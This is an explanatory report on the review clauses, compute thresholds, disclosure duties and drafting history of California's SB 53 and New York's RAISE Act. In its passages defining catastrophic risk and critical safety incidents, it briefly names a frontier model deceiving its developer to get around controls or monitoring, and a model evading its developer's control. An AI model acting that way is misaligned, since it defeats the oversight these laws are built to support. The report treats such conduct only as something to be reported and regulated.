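# Built-in update and review mechanisms in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

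## What the two laws require and when their reviews fall due

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) are state laws on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Both require the companies that train these models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to a state agency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

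Both laws also contain review clauses, which require officials to re-examine the law or its effects at set times because the technology changes quickly. *Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. According to the study, SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. That evidence may not lead to stronger rules, because most of the reviews end in a report, and a legislature would still have to act to change the law.

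### Who the laws cover

Whether either law applies depends first on how much computation went into training a model. The signed text of SB 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that is trained on a broad data set and can be adapted to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other further training, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it later. The final RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definition.

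A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory inside a big corporate group counts as large. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, by the law firm DWT, explains that businesses that only use, host or build on other companies' models are in neither category. New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It exempts the state's Empire AI research consortium and academic research at accredited New York colleges.

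California's legislators wanted SB 53 to keep up with frontier research without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They acknowledged in the bill's opening findings that models developed by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that new legislation may then be needed.

### What developers must publish and report

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which both laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human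 did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risk from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

The main public document is the frontier AI framework, which only large frontier developers have to write. The company uses it to describe, among other things, which capabilities it treats as potentially catastrophic, how it tests for them, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. The company chooses the danger thresholds and safeguards, since neither law sets them, and must then comply with its own framework. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change,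 it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and restrictions, along with a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

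Large frontier developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, in California and to a new office within the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) in New York. Under California's law, a developer can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the agency, while in New York the DFS office has to agree to it.

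The same two offices receive reports of critical safety incidents, from all frontier developers. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
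- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

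Each law has provisions that the other lacks. SB 53 protects covered employees from retaliation when they disclose dangers or violations. Covered employees are workers responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement naming their major owners and contact persons, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law.

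### Enforcement and maximum penalties

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty under SB 53's reporting rules. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In both states, a large frontier developer can be penalized if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of these duties, but neither penalty clause covers them.

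These sums are modest for the companies concerned, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the penalty. The DFS office can separately charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement.

New York's final law penalizes developers for failing to make required disclosures or to follow their own frameworks. It does not make them liable for cyberattacks or other destructive events that their systems enable, and it gives private parties no right to sue. Early press coverage made the law sound harsher. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), published on the day of the signing, described developers as liable for such events.

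### From the veto of SB 1047 to the March 2026 rewrite

SB 53 grew out of an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, who wrote SB 53, got a more demanding bill, SB 1047, through the legislature. According to the legal publication Lawfare, SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a "kill-switch" to shut models down. Newsom's veto statement, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes, called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

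The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. Under its principle of "trust but verify", companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and others check. On 9 July, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he would expand SB 53 along those lines. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the expanded bill much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

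Legislators narrowed SB 53 further before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which records the bill's successive drafts, shows that an earlier draft would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement, along with a power for the Attorney General to update a key definition. The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

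New York's bill originally differed more from California's than the final law does. The version both houses passed on 12 June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Hochul objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the bill on 19 December only after legislators had agreed to a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor approves a bill on condition that the legislature then passes agreed changes. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) judged that the changes considerably reduced the bill's reach.

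The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one that largely uses California's wording and has no ban on risky releases. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026, passed the second chamber on 11 March, and was signed by Hochul on 27 March. The two states now require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, though New York's text requires a description "in detail" and California's does not. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes these requirements as identical. The larger differences are New York's 72-hour deadline, disclosure statement, higher penalty for repeat violations, and the DFS office's power to make rules.

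### The calendar of reviews

SB 53 requires four reviews, and the RAISE Act requires one. The RAISE Act also grants rule-making power, which is the authority to change or add binding requirements without a new statute.

| Mechanism | Who carries it out | Who receives it | Date | Can it change a legal duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: advice on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer | Department of Technology | Legislature | On or before 1 January 2027, then every year | No. The Legislature must amend the law |
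| California: anonymized summary of critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature and Governor | Every year, beginning 1 January 2027 | No |
| California: anonymized summary of reports from covered employees | Attorney General | Legislature and Governor | Every year, beginning 1 January 2027 | No |
| California: plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster | A consortium of 14 members, through the Government Operations Agency | Legislature | Once, on or before 1 January 2027 | No. It concerns a public facility, and developers owe nothing under it |
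| New York: report on incidents and other developments, with any recommended changes to the law | DFS office | Governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two committees | Every year, beginning 1 January 2028 | No. The legislature must amend the law |
| New York: rules to implement the law, which may include additional reporting or publication requirements | DFS office | Developers, who must obey the rules | No deadline; the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, within the purposes of the law |

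Some of these dates are firmer than others. The Department of Technology and the CalCompute consortium must deliver "on or before" 1 January 2027, which is a clear deadline. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must each produce a yearly report "beginning" on that day. This could mean that the first report is due then, or that the yearly cycle starts then, in which case a first report later in 2027 would arguably comply. New York's law uses the same wording for its first report, with a date of 1 January 2028.

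The part of SB 53 covering the CalCompute study became operative only once the state appropriated money for it. On 1 December 2026, StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) described the consortium as preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources and workforce needs. In New York, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that by mid-November the DFS office had opened registration for large frontier developers, who must register by 1 January, and the Attorney General had announced a unit to enforce the law.

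Both laws also require large frontier developers to review their own frameworks every year. Each developer is legally bound to follow its framework, so any revision changes what the Attorney General can enforce, and revisions can loosen commitments as well as tighten them. A developer that loosens a commitment must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but neither law requires it to get a regulator's approval first.

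## Advice to lawmakers and power to change the rules

California's reviews and New York's rule-making power differ most in their possible effects. A review clause is stronger the more it can change developers' obligations without a new vote in the legislature. By this measure, there are four kinds of provision, from weakest to strongest, and they differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Kind of provision | If nobody acts | Example |
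|---|---|---|
| Duty to report facts | The law stays as it is | The California Attorney General's annual summary of reports from covered employees |
| Duty to recommend | The law stays as it is, even if an official has advised changing it | The Department of Technology's annual advice on SB 53's definitions |
| Power to make rules | The existing requirements continue until the agency writes new ones | The DFS office's power to add reporting requirements in New York |
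| Automatic change or expiry | The law changes on a set date unless legislators pass a bill to stop it | Outside audits from 2030, in a July 2025 draft of SB 53 |

Unlike a factual report, a recommendation gives legislators a specific proposal to adopt or reject, but they can ignore either one without legal consequences.

A rule-making power is stronger when the agency must use it. California's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the bill's definition of covered models by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Missing such a deadline would break the law, whereas an agency that is only permitted to make rules can leave the old text in place indefinitely.

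Automatic provisions put the burden on those who want to keep the law as it is. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* includes a chapter, on a report drawn from county data, that will lapse on 30 June 2030 unless legislators extend it. A failure to act can also be the trigger. Justia's *Government Code Section 6599.41* (2010) reproduces a clause under which a chapter would stop operating if officials had not selected a board by 1 January 1990.

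A binding update provision can make a law weaker as well as stricter. An agency with power to change a threshold could raise it, releasing some companies from their duties, and an expiry date ends the duties altogether.

California's reviews under SB 53 all fall into the two weaker kinds. The law does give the Office of Emergency Services one narrow rule-making power, to designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rules if the federal rules are at least as strict.

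### Why California built review into the law

The reasoning behind SB 53 starts from the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. John Bennett, a consultant to the State Assembly's privacy committee, discussed it in his July 2025 analysis of the bill. He took the idea from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio and his colleagues warned that if AI capabilities leap suddenly, waiting could make it too late to reduce the risk.

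SB 53 starts by collecting information from frontier developers, which know the most about their own models. Officials then summarize part of this material for legislators, who can use the summaries to write later rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Their study is partly an account by the approach's own designers, because one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group that recommended "trust but verify" to Newsom.

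The working group also wanted the law's scope to be easy to change. Its report, which Bennett quotes, asked for ways to update the numbers in any threshold and "to change the metrics altogether". Bennett argued that such changes may be needed because more efficient training could allow a model capable of catastrophic harm to fall below a computation threshold, and because computation may stop being a good indicator of danger.

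The group cited the European Union's AI Act as an example of a flexible law. By default, the act treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, as posing systemic risk. European regulators can also consider other criteria, such as test results or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to risky models that fall below the numerical thresholds.

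Gathering evidence first protects better against acting too early than against waiting too long. A law that mostly requires disclosure commits legislators to little, and they can easily repeal it if the risks turn out to be small. But the approach protects against waiting too long only if legislators respond to the evidence before serious harm occurs. Bennett made a similar point when he argued for audits, writing that accountability "should not hinge on a catastrophic safety incident".

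Starting with a modest law also has a drawback, which its supporters acknowledge. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect that California's first decisions, such as how much detail to require in frontier AI frameworks and how to sort information about incidents, will shape how the state handles AI risk for years. If they are right, weak early practices could be hard to undo even though the statute is easy to amend.

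Another difficulty is that disclosure by developers can reveal only what they know. The working group warned of this and recommended assessments by outsiders as well. One of the main questions as SB 53 moved through the Assembly was whether it would require such assessments.

### How SB 53's drafts changed

Senator Scott Wiener called the expanded bill "a work in progress" when he announced it on 9 July 2025. The text of 8 July allowed the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" by regulation, on or before 1 January 2027 and annually after that. At this stage the term meant anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. That definition would stay in force until the Attorney General adopted a regulation.

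When changing the definition, the Attorney General had to consider federal and international thresholds and input from academics, companies and open-source developers, and aim for one that companies could apply before training and outsiders could check. The new definition could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

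A week later, Wiener accepted amendments for the privacy committee's hearing on 16 July that added audits. From 2030, every large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have checked whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too vague to judge compliance. The company would have had to give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needed. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have sent a high-level summary to the Attorney General, who would have included it in an annual report to the Legislature and Governor.

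The audit requirement was the only provision in the July bill that counted as automatic on the four-part scale. Once it was law, audits would have begun in 2030 without any further decision, and companies that objected would have had to persuade legislators to repeal the requirement.

Lawmakers removed the audits first. An Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September text describes the Attorney General's power but no longer mentions audits, and CalMatters' record of the drafts shows the same order. The 5 September text then removed the Attorney General's power and instead required the Department of Technology to advise. The privacy committee considered that version on 11 September, two days before the Senate's final vote.

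The second change weakened the provision but made regular review more certain. The July text allowed the Attorney General to act but did not require a review of the evidence. The signed law requires the Department of Technology to review the evidence every year. The department cannot act on its findings, so any binding result depends entirely on the Legislature.

The amendments also reduced the evidence that later lawmakers will have. Without audits, an annual report cannot include auditors' summaries. The July bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the signed law has them send confidential summaries to the state. The July committee amendments would also have required developers to report an incident when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds, which is not among SB 53's four kinds of critical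 safety incident.

### Who wanted the changes

Wiener and the groups sponsoring the bill supported the Attorney General's power. One sponsor, the Secure AI Project, told the committee that the power followed the working group's advice on keeping thresholds up to date. It also stressed that the Attorney General could not use the power to extend the bill to small companies.

The clearest objection came from the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of technology trade groups. The coalition said it valued adaptability but did not want an official "without subject matter expertise" to decide whom the law covered, and argued that major policy decisions belonged to the Legislature. It also objected that the draft let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a large developer but not extend the law to a small company with a dangerous model.

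The coalition also saw a weakness in the word "may", which did not oblige the Attorney General to review the evidence every year and would let him do so only every five. It suggested that an annual review by a legislative oversight committee might give more assurance, but did not endorse one. The final arrangement resembles that idea, since a state department conducts the review and the Legislature keeps the power to change the rules.

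Wiener accepted the audit requirement at the committee's hearing, and Bennett argued for it in his July analysis. Bennett compared a developer that checks its own safety work to a student grading their own exam. SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had just passed both required audits, and the working group favored outside assessment. The usual objection was that there were too few qualified auditors. Bennett replied that a requirement known years in advance would help create a market for them, which is why it was set to begin in 2030.

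It is less clear who got the audits removed. Bennett's September analysis lists their removal first among changes made "to address opposition concerns", but does not link each change to a particular opponent. The industry letters in his July analysis do not show who sought the removal either, because they respond to the 8 July text, which did not yet contain the audits.

Cost may also have been one reason for moving work away from the Attorney General. His department expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants to carry out the earlier bill, and said it could not absorb the expense. But that estimate covered incident reports, investigations and enforcement, and neither analysis gives cost as the reason for dropping the rule-making power.

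The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed SB 53 unless he amended it further. Anthropic supported the September version. Bennett still presented the department's advice as a source of flexibility that New York's bill lacked. That comparison went out of date in March 2026, when New York's final text gave the DFS office power to make rules.

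### The legal form of California's reporting duties

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, provides that the department "shall assess" recent evidence and "shall make recommendations about whether and how to update" the definitions. Both steps are compulsory, but the word "whether" allows the department to recommend no change.

*Government Code section 9795*, as reproduced by Public.Law, governs how state agencies deliver reports to the Legislature. The agency files electronic copies with the Senate's secretary, the Assembly's chief clerk and the Legislative Counsel, the office that drafts bills. It also sends every member an electronic summary of no more than one page. Members get the full report only if they ask for it, though the agency also posts it on its website. The two houses note receipt in their journals. Section 9795 does not require anyone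 in the Legislature to hold a hearing, vote on the recommendations or reply to them.

SB 53 also sets no penalty for a state agency that files a report late, because its civil penalties apply to large frontier developers. The duty to file continues after a missed deadline, however. The California Law Revision Commission, a state body that recommends improvements to the state's statutes, treated overdue reports as "still enforceable" when it reviewed obsolete reporting requirements.

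The likely means of enforcement is a writ of mandate, a court order requiring an official to perform a duty the law clearly imposes. A court could probably order the Department of Technology to file a missing report. It would have much less reason to intervene over a superficial one, because courts generally defer to agencies on matters of judgment. A report that ignored the factors listed in the statute would be easier to challenge than one that addressed them briefly and recommended nothing.

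Publicity is a more practical sanction. *Government Code section 10242.5*, as published by Public.Law, requires the Legislative Counsel to keep a public online list of the reports that agencies owe, with the due date and filing date of each. Anyone can see when a report is late, but the list doesn't show the quality of reports filed on time.

The department's entry in that register, the California Legislative Counsel's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists thirteen annual due dates from 2027 to 2039. It gives the end date as "N/A" and shows no filing yet. The lack of an end date seems to conflict with section 10231.5 of the Government Code, which the California Legislature's *AB 1585* (2010) added to stop reporting duties from piling up. Under that section, a bill that creates a reporting duty should also end it within four years of taking effect. SB 53 took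 effect in January 2026, so the limit would end the department's advice around January 2030, after three or four reports.

A close reading resolves the conflict. Section 10231.5, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, directs bill drafters to include an end date, though the Legislative Counsel can omit it if the bill's requester asks. The section does not repeal a duty whose bill left the date out. Other California statutes fit this reading. The Penal Code chapter that lapses in 2030 cites section 10231.5 and states its own repeal date. Another provision in FindLaw's Government Code requires a yearly report from a state board "notwithstanding" section 10231.5 and sets no end date.

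SB 53 requires the advice "annually thereafter", and the register treats this duty as permanent. The best reading is that the advice continues until the Legislature repeals the requirement, and that 2039 is only the last date the register lists. This keeps the review from expiring unnoticed, but it also means that legislators will never face a deadline to renew it or let it end.

### Is SB 53 hard to update?

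Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the department's duty to advise. The law firm Orrick wrote in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the law "is designed to evolve". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) that the law "lacks updateability".

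Orrick's description is partly right, because the law's coverage can change while its text stays the same. As computing power gets cheaper and investment grows, more models will pass 10^26 operations and more developers may come under the law. But a fixed threshold can cover models that are no longer advanced and miss a dangerous model that was trained with less computing power. Fixing either problem requires a new definition, which only the Legislature can adopt.

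ARI's criticism is mainly about Congress. The group was arguing against copying SB 53 into federal law, where an update can take years even when most people agree that it is needed. It conceded that California's legislature, like many others, passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and could probably update the law if necessary. ARI wanted any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers, which incidents developers must report and what their safety frameworks must contain. California's July draft would have let the Attorney General change only the definition of a large developer.

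The concession holds up reasonably well on speed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, so legislators returned to the subject quickly. They also don't have to wait for the Department of Technology's advice before amending the law. Still, the advisory route is slower than the one it replaced. Under the July draft, a new definition could have applied from 1 January 2027. Advice delivered on that date could lead to a bill in autumn 2027 and, if it followed SB 53's timetable, a change in January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect sooner but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

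Frequent legislation does not reliably produce stronger rules. Each new bill gives opponents another chance to negotiate, and legislators can weaken a law as easily as they can strengthen it. For example, in July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee voted 10 to 0 for a version of SB 53 with outside audits and a rule-making power. Eight weeks later, it was considering a version with neither.

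## California's annual review of who counts as a frontier developer

Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to advise the Legislature each year on the three definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers. The section sets an aim for each definition and lists five matters for the department to consider. Some of these requirements conflict, so the department will have to decide which matter most.

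### The three definitions and their aims

The definitions build on one another, so a change to the first affects the other two. The aims in the table come from the text on Public.Law, and the current definitions come from the California Department of Technology's consultation page.

| Definition | Current test | Whom or what it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later modifications | Foundation models at the frontier of AI development |
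| Frontier developer | A person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it | Developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Well-resourced frontier developers |

The department must also consider whether the definitions accurately reflect technological developments, the scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards.

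The aims describe a position relative to other developers, but the current test for a frontier model is a fixed number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper on how governments could monitor computing power, estimates that the computing power used to train leading systems doubles about every six months. At that pace, the largest training run in two years would be 16 times the size of today's largest. Read literally, the aims would then support a higher threshold, and companies that had fallen behind would no longer count as frontier developers.

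More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can reach the same capability with less computation. The department therefore has to decide whether "the frontier" means the biggest training runs or the most capable models. SB 53's purpose of limiting catastrophic risk favors defining it by capability, but the section does not settle the question.

The current wording also has no time limit. It covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that trained one and then left the field would still be a frontier developer years later. The department could recommend adding a limit, since the aim is to cover developers who are themselves at the frontier.

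The Department of Technology advises only on which developers are covered, not on duties such as reporting incidents sooner, hiring outside auditors or writing stricter frameworks. Governor Newsom sought advice on those subjects from the Government Operations Agency. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, he asked the agency to examine four possible amendments: outside auditors working inside laboratories, independent checks on companies' safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a broader definition of critical safety incidents. None of the four would change the definitions that the department reviews.

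### Five factors and where they conflict

In making its recommendations, the department must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations, aligning with any federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how early people can tell whether a definition covers them, ideally before they start to train or deploy a model;
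- how complex it is to determine whether a definition covers a person or model, with a preference for simpler tests;
- whether people other than the developer can verify the answer.

The section does not rank these factors. The last three resemble considerations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which also shows why a single test is unlikely to satisfy all of them. A developer can estimate its training computation in advance, because it needs the figure for its budget, but outsiders may have to monitor the developer's computers to verify the amount used. The developer can measure a model's capabilities only after training, though outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test. The developer can measure the model's effect on the public only after release.

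The working group warned that a policy can fail when companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, because so many conclude that it does not. It cited an earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

Simplicity conflicts with accuracy. The European Union's additional criteria help its regulators find risky models that a single numerical threshold would miss, but they make it harder for a company to predict whether the rules will apply to it.

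Outside thresholds conflict with each other too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, observes that countries and US states disagree on definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation. New York uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations, while the European Union's is 10^25. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, also used 10^26.

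Adopting Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations would widen SB 53 considerably. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that threshold in June 2025, from 12 developers. Far fewer had passed 10^26. California's definition would also no longer match New York's, so companies would have to work with both.

### A training run close to the threshold

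A simple calculation shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model is covered. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Parameters are the learned numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text, often parts of words, on which it trains. Suppose that a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^25 operations

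Suppose a company initially trains a model with 8.4 × 10^25 operations, which is 16 percent below the threshold of 10^26. The company then improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. If this takes another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.04 × 10^26, which is 4 percent above the threshold, and the model counts as a frontier model.

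The company's plans affect when it becomes a frontier developer. If it intended from the start to do both stages, it arguably met the definition as soon as training began, because the definition includes computing power that a developer "intends to use". If it decided later to add the reinforcement learning, it met the definition later. An outsider would therefore need to know the company's plans, as well as its hardware, to work out the date.

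Most outsiders know much less than that. Suppose an analyst knows the number of parameters but can estimate the number of tokens only to within 25 percent. The estimate for the first stage then runs from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26 operations, so the analyst cannot tell whether that stage alone crossed the threshold. It would have crossed at about 41.7 trillion tokens, only 19 percent more than the model actually used. Estimating is harder still for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, because the calculation must then use only the parameters active on each token.

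Developers can also calculate the total from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed used. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training existing models, applies this method, which comes from the European Union's guidelines. One training stage ran on 128 chips for just under four days and took about 8.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/1,200 of California's threshold.

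The same paper counts 32 additional chips that ran a second AI model to score answers during each stage of reinforcement learning. SB 53 includes computing for reinforcement learning but does not specify whether to count scoring. The model in the example is so close to the threshold that counting the scoring could determine whether the law covers it.

Published estimates of how many models exceed SB 53's threshold differ. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts thought only a few did. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* said that none did and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above existing training runs, yet it counted about five to eight companies as covered. Carnegie's account is more plausible. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 had already reached 10^25 operations in March 2023, so the threshold of 10^26 was at most ten times the largest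 existing training run when SB 53 passed.

The number of models above the compute threshold is likely to rise quickly. The law firm Crowell's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast of around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Nobody can confirm such figures independently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examined the European, American and British approaches and found that none had a technical way to check the training compute that companies report.

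### Capable models below the threshold

A model can be among the most capable in the world and still fall below 10^26 operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the standard case, and the working group's report cites it as proof that small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models. The report lists DeepSeek's R1 and QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, among the notable frontier models of March 2025. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters, so by the formula above it would have needed more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold, about 15 times as many as the model in the earlier example.

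Distillation, one of several ways developers can get more capability from less training, trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) points out that the student can rival the teacher with far less computation of its own. A company covered by SB 53 could train a large model, distill it, and release only the smaller one, which might not count as a frontier model. Curl suggests adding the teacher's computation to the student's total. This would close the gap, but someone would have to trace which models were distilled from which, and developers do not always disclose how much computation the teacher used.

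Another way is to use more computation when the model runs. A model can write out longer chains of reasoning, for example, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating this kind of computation, gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations but might take only 10^24 in a system that makes up the difference when it runs. SB 53's threshold counts only training, so the law would treat the two systems differently even if they were equally dangerous.

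Lowering the threshold would cover some of these models, but also many harmless ones, since probably few models at any given level of computation can do serious damage. A threshold low enough to cover the 10^24 system would also cover models from many companies far from the frontier, contrary to the aims of section 22757.14.

### Companies that build on another developer's model

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Curl says the statute seems to require a company that fine-tunes one of these models to count the computation used to train the original. His example is Airbnb, a home-rental company that makes extensive use of Alibaba's Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough version for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer.

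Curl is right that the definition of a frontier model counts the original training run. But to be a frontier developer, a person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold, a condition the California Department of Technology quotes in full on its consultation page. The natural reading is that Airbnb would have to perform more than 10^26 operations itself, and ordinary fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that.

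A regulator could argue that the computation used in the original training run counts as the fine-tuning company's own, because the condition refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include that run. However, the condition would then add almost nothing, because any company that fine-tuned a frontier model would satisfy it. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect.

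This narrower reading exempts Airbnb, but Curl worries that companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, could also avoid the law while bringing open models close to the frontier. The original developer may owe duties for the version it released, but it does not control what others do with that version.

Curl proposes a compromise in which California would count all the computation behind a model but treat a company as a frontier developer only if AI development is a substantial part of its business. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. The proposal fits the aim of covering developers who are themselves at the frontier. It does less well on simplicity, because someone would have to decide what "substantial" means, and on verification, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much computation Qwen took. The Department of Technology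 can only recommend a new definition, although Curl writes that it "can update" the current one.

### Laboratories with little revenue

The revenue test can miss a new laboratory that raises billions of dollars from investors and trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but sells almost nothing. The laboratory would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a frontier AI framework or face SB 53's civil penalties.

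The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

The July 2025 committee amendments introduced a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid burdening smaller startups. By September the threshold was $500 million, one of several changes made in response to opposition concerns, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Companies with that much revenue can easily afford to write and publish safety documents, which is a practical advantage of the higher threshold. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and it can also understate what a company can afford. Investors' money is a resource too, so the department could recommend counting it and still keep to the aim of covering "well-resourced" developers.

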